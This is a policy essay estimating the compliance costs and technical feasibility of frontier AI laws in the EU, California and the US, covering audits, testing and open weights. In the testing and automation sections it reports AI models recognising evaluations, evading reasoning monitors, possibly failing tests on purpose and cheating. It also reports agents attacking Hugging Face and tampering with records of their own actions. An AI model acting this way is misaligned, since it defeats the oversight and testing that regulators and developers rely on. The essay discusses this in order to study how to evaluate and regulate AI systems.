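The Future Society, a think tank, published its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* in December 2023, during the final negotiations over the Act. It wanted strict rules for general-purpose models and used its cost estimate to argue for them, but the paper sets out the assumptions in enough detail for readers to check the arithmetic.

The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft of the duties for these models, because it was the most demanding version under negotiation. It compared that cost with the investment needed to build a model. For GPT-4, that investment came to €457 million: €289 million for about 25,000 chips, €124 million for other hardware, €41 million for staff for a year and €2 million for electricity. For other models, it scaled the hardware and electricity costs in proportion to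 training compute and kept the staff cost the same.

For internal testing, it assumed that a developer would add five people to its existing safety testers. Three would be lawyers or operations staff on €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers on about €425,000, the highest salary it found advertised. Three months of their time would cost €362,500. Each tenfold increase in training compute would make the work take a third longer.

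The Future Society assumed that outside evaluators would charge $3,000 a day for ten days a month, plus a flat €30,000, and that the developer would assign one and a half employees to help them. The evaluation would take one month for most models and three for the largest. It put the chance that a model would fail and need a second evaluation at 10% for the smallest model in its analysis and 90% for the largest.

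The last item is €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system (a company's written procedures for keeping its products up to standard). The table combines these assumptions.

| Training operations | Investment in the model | Internal testing | Outside testing | Documents and quality system | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €362,500 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
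| 10^25 | €234 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €507,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The final law differs from the draft in ways that both lower and raise the cost. It reserves the heavier duties for models above 10^25 operations, so the 1.34% case mostly no longer applies. It also doesn't require a quality management system for general-purpose models, which accounts for about €330,000 of every total. But The Future Society didn't estimate the cost of the final law's duties on security, risk mitigation and incident reporting, and security alone could easily cost more than everything in the table.

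The percentages also depend on what counts as the investment. The Future Society charged the purchase of a whole chip cluster to a single model, although a developer can reuse the chips for the next one. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, put the 2023 cost of training with 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million. The same compliance work would cost about 1.5% of that, some twenty times The Future Society's percentage. If the compliance estimate were also ten times too low, compliance would cost 15% as much as the training run.

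Training budgets have changed since 2023, which can raise or lower the share spent on compliance. The share falls when a developer spends more on each model, because the fixed compliance work is then a smaller part of the total. But better chips make computation cheaper, so a company can cross a legal threshold with a smaller budget and spend a larger share of it on compliance. If hardware and electricity for a model trained with 10^25 operations fell to a tenth of their 2023 cost, The Future Society's method would put compliance at 1.6% instead of 0.42%.

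A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a smaller budget. If a compliance program cost $10 million regardless of the model, it would equal 1% of the cost of a $1 billion model and 20% of the cost of a $50 million one.

### Where 17% and €400,000 come from

Critics of the AI Act often claim that compliance adds 17% to the cost of an AI system, or that it costs a small company €400,000. Both numbers go back to the European Commission's 2021 *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote it before the Commission proposed the law.

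To get the 17%, the researchers assumed that an average AI system was worth €170,000, based on the prices software firms quoted online for custom AI. They then estimated that employees would spend about 343 hours a year on five requirements: managing training data, keeping records, informing users, providing human oversight, and making the system robust and accurate. At €32 an hour, that came to €10,977. Adding €500 for data, €5,000 for security tests and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time brought the total to €29,277, which is 17.2% of €170,000.

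The researchers assumed that the cost would rise in proportion to the value of the system. That assumption is convenient for estimating the total cost across a market of small products, but it fails badly for a frontier model. For the €2 billion model that The Future Society costed, it would give €343 million, about 240 times the think tank's own estimate.

The European Commission study's estimate is questionable even for small systems because it assumes a wage of €32 an hour. Most of the experts at a workshop for the study thought this was too low for AI specialists, as did Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament. Doubling the wage would raise the compliance cost per system to about €53,000, or 31% of the €170,000 cost of building it, although higher salaries would raise the building cost too.

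The €400,000 figure comes from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who estimated what a medical device company with 100 employees and no quality management system would pay to launch one device. Setting up and auditing the necessary systems and getting the device through its assessment would cost between €193,000 and €330,050. Keeping up with the rules would cost another €71,400 a year, for a maximum of €401,450 in the first year. A firm that already had a quality management system, as most established companies in that industry do, would pay at most €174,800 upfront.

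CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) objects to how the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used these figures. The 17% applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets into a school, and only when a company does none of the required work already. CEPS assumed that about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. It also guessed that the €400,000 came from adding the €330,000 upfront cost to the €71,400 yearly cost.

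The figures kept spreading after the correction. The Center for Data Innovation had written that a small business could pay "up to" €400,000, but Voss's paper, a few months later, gave the cost of a quality management system as "at least" that much. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, still cite both €400,000 and 17%, but present each as an upper estimate. Legislators cannot use either figure to work out what California's law costs OpenAI.

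### The €31 billion claim

In March 2026, the director general of DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, argued for delaying parts of the AI Act in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). The article never explains the number in its headline, which matches the one in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (Mueller, 2021), the Center for Data Innovation report that CEPS had criticized.

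CEPS suspected that Mueller had applied its highest estimate to all AI spending, and the arithmetic supports this. One set of figures in the European Commission study adds up to €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025, assuming that growth is fast, every AI system has legal duties, and no company already does any of the required work. Under the assumptions CEPS considered realistic, the five-year total is €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion including the cost of official product assessments.

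When Tech Monitor put the Commission's objections to Mueller, he defended his number, saying that sectors worth up to 35% of the European economy were exposed to the law and that the 10% assumption was arbitrary. The Commission answered that most uses of AI in those sectors would not count as high-risk, and that companies had to make their products robust anyway to sell them. Mueller asked why, in that case, the law was needed.

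His question applies to frontier rules too. A duty that most developers already meet can still be useful if it stops a company from dropping its tests when competition gets harder, or if it requires tests from a rival that never ran any. But if supporters call a law nearly free because companies already comply, they cannot also credit it with all the safety those companies provide.

In the body of her article, Bonefeld-Dahl puts the cost of the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year. Her source, DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025), attributes the number to the 2021 study and assumes that the law covers 10% of AI products. But in that study, €3.3 billion is the compliance cost for the whole world in 2025. The figure for the EU is €726 million, so DIGITALEUROPE seems to have copied the global figure by mistake.

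She also writes that a company with 50 workers could face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, plus up to €150,000 a year. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which dozens of business associations signed, gives nearly the same range. The €320,000 figure is the 2021 study's maximum for a 50-person firm without a quality system, and it already includes the first year's running costs. The €600,000 figure comes from a German industry study. Judging by Bonefeld-Dahl's notes, it combines €200,000 for certification with €400,000 in yearly staff and operating costs, so calling it an initial cost is misleading.

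The associations' complaint may still be fair for the companies they have in mind, which make machinery, medical devices and radio equipment and already follow strict safety laws. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production line kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but dropped the project after looking at the paperwork the AI Act would require. That loss came from the rules for high-risk products, and changing the rules for frontier models would not have prevented it.

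The EU has accepted part of the industry's argument about compliance costs. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that a package of changes to the EU's AI, cybersecurity and data rules could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It gives no separate figure for frontier developers.

### Official hours and chatbot estimates

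American cost estimates usually start with the hours a company will need to comply. Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suspected that officials were underestimating those hours. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours.

Only one of the three rules he tested concerned frontier models. It was a Biden administration proposal to require companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Officials expected compliance to take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. The other two rules came from California's privacy law and covered thousands of ordinary businesses.

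| Rule | Official estimate for the first year | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reports on frontier models | 333 hours | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 hours | 90–250 | 400–580 for Claude and Grok together | See Claude |
| California rules on automated decisions | Up to 360 hours | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |

Rinehart concludes that officials may systematically underestimate the burden of compliance. The first-year figures support him only in part, since ChatGPT's estimates were lower than the official ones for two of the three rules. The chatbots' estimates for later years were closer to each other, and for the California rules they were much higher than the state's. But Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic", and the chatbots, which were role-playing compliance officers, had no records of hours actually worked.

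The disagreement hardly matters for a frontier developer. At the $100 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, even Claude's figure of 1,140 hours comes to about $115,000. The chief executive of a crypto payments company guessed that the federal reports would cost a company up to $815,500 a year. That is less than 0.2% of revenue even for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer under the state laws. The federal proposal covered only reporting, so its costs don't include running tests or securing a model.

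Invoices and staff records from companies that already comply would be much better evidence of what compliance costs. No such figures seem to be public for SB 53 or the EU's rules on general-purpose models, even though developers have worked under both for most of a year. Companies that want to convince legislators that the existing laws are expensive could publish their own spending figures.

Banking suggests how high costs could go under much closer supervision, which some people have proposed for AI developers. O'Keefe and Frazier cite HSBC's estimate that it spent $750 million to $800 million a year on preventing financial crime, a quarter of its US operating budget. HSBC was not a typical bank, because it was then under a money-laundering settlement with US prosecutors. Still, its spending suggests that some frontier rules could cost more than a quarterly report.

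### Why delay can cost more than paperwork

The 2021 study did not estimate what it called "a major opportunity cost – that of delayed market entry". The Future Society likewise counted the salaries of people who might spend three months evaluating a large model, but not the sales a developer would lose if it had to hold back the model during that time.

Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of roughly $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn summarizes. If a company with that revenue expected a new model to bring in a tenth of it, each day of delay would hold back about $18 million in sales, and a 30-day delay would hold back about $530 million. The $10 million cost of the compliance program in the earlier example equals about 13 hours of those sales.

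The company would lose less than $530 million. Some customers would wait for the new model or keep paying for an old one, so part of the revenue would arrive later instead of being lost. Some of the revenue would also have gone toward the expensive chips and electricity needed to run the model for customers, so the lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue. The next table shows the lost profit under different invented assumptions.

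| Share of the delayed sales lost for good | Lost profit if the company keeps 20 cents of each dollar | Lost profit if it keeps 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11 million | $27 million |
| 50% | $53 million | $134 million |
| 100% | $107 million | $267 million |

Even in the mildest case, the delay costs slightly more than the compliance program. The share of sales lost for good depends mainly on competitors. If every developer faces the same delay, fewer customers will switch, and the loss will be smaller.

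Anthropic's experience in June 2026 is a reason for some caution about the larger cost figures. The company had to disable its two most powerful models for 18 days, yet Kahn reports that its yearly revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August. The interruption did not stop this rapid growth, though nobody can say how much faster revenue would have grown without it.

Public construction in the US shows the same gap between the cost of paperwork and the burden of delay. Before a major federal project, agencies must write an environmental impact statement. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, which put the cost of a statement at $250,000 to $2 million. The average statement took 1,675 days, more than four and a half years. For a developer waiting to build a power line, that delay matters far more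 than the cost of the document.

This changes which frontier rules look expensive. A law that requires $50 million of tests could cost a large developer less than one that requires a single form and a month's wait for a signature. Testing causes no delay if evaluators can work while the company is still training the model and preparing the product, but it can cause a long one if they have to wait for the finished model or if too few qualified evaluators are available. For legislators who want to keep costs down, deadlines and staffing therefore matter more than the length of the reports they require.

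A company's lost sales are a poor measure of whether a delay was worthwhile, because they leave out what the public loses by waiting for a better tool and the harm people avoid if evaluators find a serious flaw.

### How accurate past forecasts were

Regulators have forecast compliance costs for decades, and economists have checked some of those forecasts against the actual costs. The best-known comparison, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000) by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, examined more than two dozen rules, mostly US rules on the environment and workplace safety. It found that regulators had overestimated the total cost more often than they had underestimated it.

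In many cases, the total cost was lower than forecast because companies had cut less pollution than regulators expected, so the benefits were probably lower too. The economists found that the main US environmental and workplace safety agencies overestimated the cost per unit of pollution avoided about as often as they underestimated it. Forecasts were more consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives and let companies find the cheapest method.

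The same thing could easily happen with frontier rules. SB 53 would cost companies very little if they wrote vague frameworks and reported almost nothing, but the law would have failed. Comparisons of actual costs with forecasts should therefore account for how much testing and reporting the companies did.

Technology can also make a rule cheaper than expected. O'Keefe and Frazier point to the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's limits on emissions from power stations. Later estimates of its cost were much lower than the first ones, largely because renewable energy had become cheaper. The plan never took effect, so this example only compares forecasts.

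Nuclear power, by contrast, became more expensive as safety rules kept growing and changing. Quality requirements have added an estimated 23% to the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41% to the cost of steel. Frontier AI has features of both the solar and nuclear industries. Testing tools may get cheaper quickly, as solar panels did. But as models become more dangerous, regulators are likely to demand more, as they did with reactors, and developers release new models far more often than companies build power stations.

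Official estimates of compliance costs can be too high or too low. Rinehart cites a 2018 GAO review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, in which one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on their analysts' judgment and had little way to check an estimate once a rule was in force. A frontier AI law could avoid this problem by requiring developers to report their compliance costs to the regulator each year in a standard format.

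### Whether AI will make compliance cheap

The legal scholars O'Keefe and Frazier think much of the cost of compliance may soon disappear because AI systems will do the work. They agree on this although they place themselves on opposite sides of the general debate about regulating AI. They expect AI agents to run safety tests, watch for incidents, write transparency reports, track changes in the law and answer regulators' questions. If so, the same level of safety will cost less each year.

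That would be a reason to worry less about a rule's long-term cost, but it doesn't help a company that must comply before the tools are ready. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a rule from taking effect until AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price.

In their example, Congress passes a law against exporting certain AI models without permission. It covers models trained with more than $10 million worth of computing that could greatly help an amateur engineer a pathogen. Experts currently have to do much of the testing for this by hand, which a large company can afford and a small one may not. The law would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary found an automated test that met these conditions:

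- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones.
- It costs no more than $10,000 per model and is available to every company on fair terms.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily check.

The numbers are only placeholders, but they illustrate the advantage of a trigger. A compute or revenue threshold exempts small companies from a rule, whereas a trigger would limit the cost for every company. Software developers would also know that there is a market for a cheap test.

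Harmful capabilities may arrive before the automated test does. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this and say that the choice depends on whether a legislator is more afraid of regulating too early or too late. The events of 2026 make the fear of regulating too late more reasonable. By July, AI agents could break into other companies' systems, and a trigger tied to reliable automated monitoring might well have kept a containment rule from applying to them. A legislator could reduce this risk by adding a date when the rule takes effect regardless.

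Some costs would remain even with excellent tools. An AI agent cannot guard a data center, and some safety tests need people to attack the model. Most importantly, automation cannot shorten a waiting period set by law. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a six-month period in which a developer may not distribute its most advanced model. Automation also could not shorten the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposed.

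Automation would reduce paperwork costs the most, but these are already the smallest compliance cost for large developers. It would save them more if it also made testing faster. If an automated evaluation took two days instead of three months and regulators accepted the result, a company that needed approval could sell its model almost three months sooner, which would be worth far more than the evaluators' fees.

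Regulators would have to trust the result, though. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that companies might feed a compliance tool incomplete information or manipulate it into approving them. The model being tested could also tamper with records, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did with records of their own actions. A developer that used one model to check another would need some protection against either model doing this.

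Marino and Lane, computer scientists at Cambridge, argue that companies will have to automate compliance because AI systems are becoming too large and change too often to check by hand. They describe a program in which an "Inspector" compares the system with the law and a "Mechanic" fixes any problems, for example by retraining a biased model. The Inspector then checks the system again.

The paper lists requirements for such a program but does not provide a working example. The Inspector would need complete and current information about the system, including data from outside suppliers. If a supplier keeps its data confidential, the developer needs a way to verify claims about the data without seeing it, a problem researchers have not yet solved.

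## Whether developers can do what the rules ask

A developer may call a duty infeasible because it is impossible, because the methods for it are still crude, or because the company could perform it but would rather not, perhaps for good commercial reasons. Recalling a model, for example, is impossible once strangers have copied its weights. Developers can attempt to test for dangerous capabilities, but some of the tests are still crude.

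Developers cannot meet an impossible duty, however much time or money they have. A duty that relies on immature methods may only need a later start date or money for research. When a company objects to a duty it could meet but doesn't want to, the objection is about cost, so legislators can weigh that cost against the duty's benefits. Most duties in frontier laws mix these types, so a company can cite the impossible part of a duty while a supporter cites the easy part.

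### Deciding which developers a law covers

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois set a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the most powerful models, but it no longer does so reliably. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of those models' training compute had typically been too high.

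*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic that the totals include the later stages of training. A reply points out that "most" does not rule out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

California's law covers Anthropic if even one of its models has crossed the threshold, but many of the duties apply to particular models. A developer must publish a transparency report only for a new frontier model, so it could release one of the world's most capable models without a report if training used 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. A rival that had never crossed the threshold would have no duties under the law, however large its revenue.

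Because SB 53 also counts later training, an update can push a model over the threshold. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The total of 9 × 10^25 is below the threshold. If an update adds 2 × 10^25, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would count as a frontier model under the law, even if it is hardly more dangerous than the version already on sale.

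The computing used to train a model is harder to count when another model helps to train it. If a large model writes practice material for a smaller one, the large model's computing may or may not count toward the smaller one's total. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 include the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Developers can calculate this, so the duty is feasible, but the total is becoming a less useful measure of how dangerous a model is.

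Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than greater computing power. If better algorithms halved the operations needed for a given capability every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2027. Anthropic seems to have expected its models to exceed the threshold. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted by Willison (2025), reports that the company told him Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model, but that future models would be much bigger.

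Legislators could lower the threshold to the EU's 10^25 operations, which would bring in more of the efficient models but also more companies. Sacks warned in October that a bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St. His later estimate that leading models use about 10^27 operations looks far too high for most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. His warning about the future is more plausible, because cheaper chips will let more start-ups reach 10^25.

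Each alternative to compute has its own blind spot.

| Criterion | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training | Dangerous models built with efficient methods |
| Company revenue | Easy to verify, and spares firms that cannot afford compliance | A well-funded laboratory with little to sell |
| Research spending | Covers work on models that a company never releases | A cheap model with a dangerous ability |
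| Measured capability | Closest to the harm that worries legislators | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |

A California bill introduced on December 8 combines two of these criteria. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and has a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. They support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors. Because the spending test already exempts most start-ups, the compute threshold can be low enough to cover a big developer that trains efficiently.

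OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, a measure somewhere between compute and capability. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to train models below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

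Lawmakers can already define a workable group of companies by using money and compute together, but they cannot yet define one by dangerous capabilities alone, because the tests for those capabilities are not good enough.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The industry's strongest complaint about feasibility is that regulators want firm answers from testing methods that are still experimental. Some of the best testers agree that testing is getting harder.

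A typical test for biological risk is a controlled trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps. Some developers decide beforehand which capabilities would be intolerable without strong safeguards, so that they can't change the threshold after seeing the result.

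If the novices with the model do much better than those without it, the developer has good evidence that the model can help people do the task. A test that finds no improvement can't show that the model will never help anyone do it, because other people might use the model more skillfully or give it better tools.

Even when a test is realistic, passing it doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 1% of the time. A company that runs the model a million times a day could still see nearly 10,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

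Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR summarizes a model's abilities by its time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly everything in the test and METR had few longer tasks.

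By November, METR had added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the interval for Opus 4.6 spans roughly 13 months of progress. A regulator enforcing a 24-hour limit could not have told whether the model was far past the limit or almost eight months of progress short of it.

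Longer tasks fix this only for a while. To know that a task takes a skilled person 100 hours, testers normally have to pay somebody to spend 100 hours on it, and after another doubling they need a task twice as long.

Some dangerous abilities cannot be scored automatically. Automated AI research, for example, depends partly on judgment, such as choosing which question to investigate. METR therefore asked models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers grade them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The result is informative, but it depends on the opinions of a few experts, and a developer facing a ban could easily find others who disagreed.

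Legislators also have to be careful with the units they use to measure AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A law that restricted any company whose models' time horizons grew tenfold in a year would therefore punish companies equally for very different amounts of progress.

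Testing is also difficult because models increasingly recognize tests. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its report on the model's abilities and risks, found that the model showed more signs of recognizing an evaluation. Passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* show that in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently in actual use, and a model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose.

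Testers have tried to catch this by reading what models write while they reason. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). This method works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing reasonably well. The findings on GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that testers will be less able to rely on the method.

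These limits matter more for some laws than for others. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk and then to do what they said, which they can do with imperfect tests. The EU asks for state-of-the-art evaluation, so its standard rises as the science improves. A law that let officials block a model after a test found a dangerous ability would also be workable, because positive results, unlike negative ones, are reliable.

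No developer could honestly comply with a licensing law that required it to show that its model could not cause a catastrophe. MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act could avoid this problem by having officials judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but they would have to go well beyond the test scores to make that judgment.

### Finding qualified auditors

An outside auditor can check things that a score doesn't show, such as whether a company tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities or left out a bad result. The objections are that too few people can do this work, that auditors have no agreed standards, and that they would need to see valuable secrets. President Trump made a similar point in September, saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

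Trump nevertheless signed an accord on September 29 that relies on such outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, promised to introduce "robust internal controls" and have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work. A committee of each company's board would review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026) note that the text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House did not announce a way to enforce it.

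The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines agreed with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the deadlines are still voluntary and that the auditors have no set date to finish. The deadlines also overlap awkwardly with the states' timetables.

| Date | What is due | Legal force |
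|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Accord companies hire an auditor, form a safety monitoring team and announce a plan for technical controls | Voluntary |
| January 1, 2027 | California's SB 813, on organizations that assess AI systems, takes effect | Voluntary for developers |
| January 31, 2027 | Accord companies have minimum internal standards for their controls and aim to hold a board review | Voluntary |
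| January 1, 2028 | Yearly audits begin in Illinois | Mandatory for large developers |
| January 1, 2029 | California's AI auditor registry must exist | Binding on the state agency |

Six rich companies can hire auditors by the end of December, but the auditors will arrive a month before the companies have to set minimum standards for the controls being audited. Meeting the deadline will therefore show only that developers can hire auditors. The first published audits will be much better evidence of whether auditing works.

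California's two new laws were meant to help with auditing standards and the supply of auditors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes California as the third state to adopt an official framework for AI audits, after Connecticut and Virginia. SB 813 sets up independent verification organizations. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, they must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The state has until 2029 to open the registry, according to the bill text published by CalMatters.

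An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write audit standards, according to a California Assembly analysis, with a minimum standard covering compliance with the law and an advanced one reflecting the best emerging practice. Legislators removed the commission and both standards on August 24. They also made clear that no developer has to hire a verification organization.

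BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed those cuts but still called the framework "premature". Auditors do lack agreed standards, but BSA also praised the removal of the body that would have written some, so its complaint looks partly like an objection to audits themselves. BSA said it was concerned about a framework specific to one state, so national standards might address that concern.

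Independent evaluators are as scarce as expert ones, because people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them can usually find work at the companies they would audit. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues urge California to strengthen its network of evaluators, but the report's own contributors illustrate the difficulty. Since working on it, one has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI and a third has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

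Established assessment firms could add staff more quickly, but checking security records is different from judging whether a biology test was hard enough. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs one such firm, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so it has an interest in the answer, but the question is still a good one because a public registry will not reveal a careless audit unless somebody checks the work.

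Developers can let outsiders examine confidential information without making it public, at least when they are willing to cooperate. In October 2026, Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything confidential, while METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, but METR still published its main conclusions about risk.

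An auditor can see secrets without publishing them, but readers then have to trust the auditor. A regulator with the unredacted report could check the reasoning on readers' behalf. METR had access to the hidden evidence but writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Auditors can now check whether a company keeps its written promises, although the first audits will probably be uneven in quality. An audit of whether a model is safe enough has all the weaknesses of the tests it relies on, and too few people are trained to do one. Some of that shortage will last as long as audits are optional, because few people will train for a job that no company has to pay for.

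### Shutdown, incident reports and open weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in June in response to the export control directive. Stopping a rogue agent is harder because somebody has to notice it first, and OpenAI did not know for days that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Switching off the model also would not remove a program that an agent had left running on another company's computer.

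Incident reporting has a similar limit, because a developer can't report incidents it hasn't discovered. A company that monitors its agents less closely will therefore have fewer to report.

A regulator could correct for this by asking how closely each company monitors its agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how well they can oversee and interrupt their agents' actions. A low incident count would be reassuring if the company monitored its agents thoroughly, but would mean very little if it checked only a small sample of their work. Anthropic has published its own figures, so at least one developer can provide this information.

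Publishing a model's weights changes what a developer is able to do.

| Task | Model on the developer's servers | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Possible before and after release | Possible, but most useful before release |
| Publish a safety report | Possible | Possible |
| Watch for misuse | Possible through usage records | Impossible on other people's computers |
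| Report incidents | Those the company detects | Those it hears about |
| Repair a safeguard | The repair reaches every user | The repair reaches only those who install it |
| Shut the model down | Possible | Impossible once others have copies |

Developers of open-weight models are right to reject any duty to monitor or recall every copy. The EU's power to have a dangerous model withdrawn would achieve little once thousands of people had downloaded it. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, avoided this problem by limiting its shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

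Developers who publish their weights have a much weaker case if they object to testing before publication. A developer fully controls the model until it posts the weights, and it can't correct a mistake afterwards. Users can also retrain a published model to ignore its safeguards, so a useful test has to measure what the model can do without them. A cautious developer could offer the model on its own servers for some months, watch how people misuse it and only then publish the weights. This isn't technically difficult, but the developer could lose users and reputation by waiting.

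Open-weight models also limit how long any later shutdown can be effective. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in its *Data Insights* in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed closed models in cyber capabilities by 6 to 7 months. If a government forced a developer to withdraw a model because of its hacking ability, a comparable model that nobody could withdraw might appear about half a year later. The delay could still be valuable if software companies used it to fix the flaws the first model had found.

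### What developers already do

A duty that several competing companies already perform is hard to call impossible. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues applied this idea to the third draft of the EU's code of practice. Their report, *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, examines the draft's 16 safety and security commitments, which apply only to developers of the most advanced models.

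Stelling and colleagues searched companies' public documents, including safety frameworks and the model cards that accompany new releases, for passages relevant to each measure. They covered more than a dozen companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

This is good evidence against the claim that the draft as a whole was unworkable. It is weaker evidence that companies were already complying, which Stelling and colleagues say they did not try to assess. A company may promise a test and then run it poorly, or do careful work that it never describes publicly. A passage can also be relevant to a measure without meeting all of it. For the remaining measures, fewer than five companies had published anything relevant, so a smaller developer might have had no example to copy.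 The drafters later changed the code, so the results do not apply exactly to the final text.

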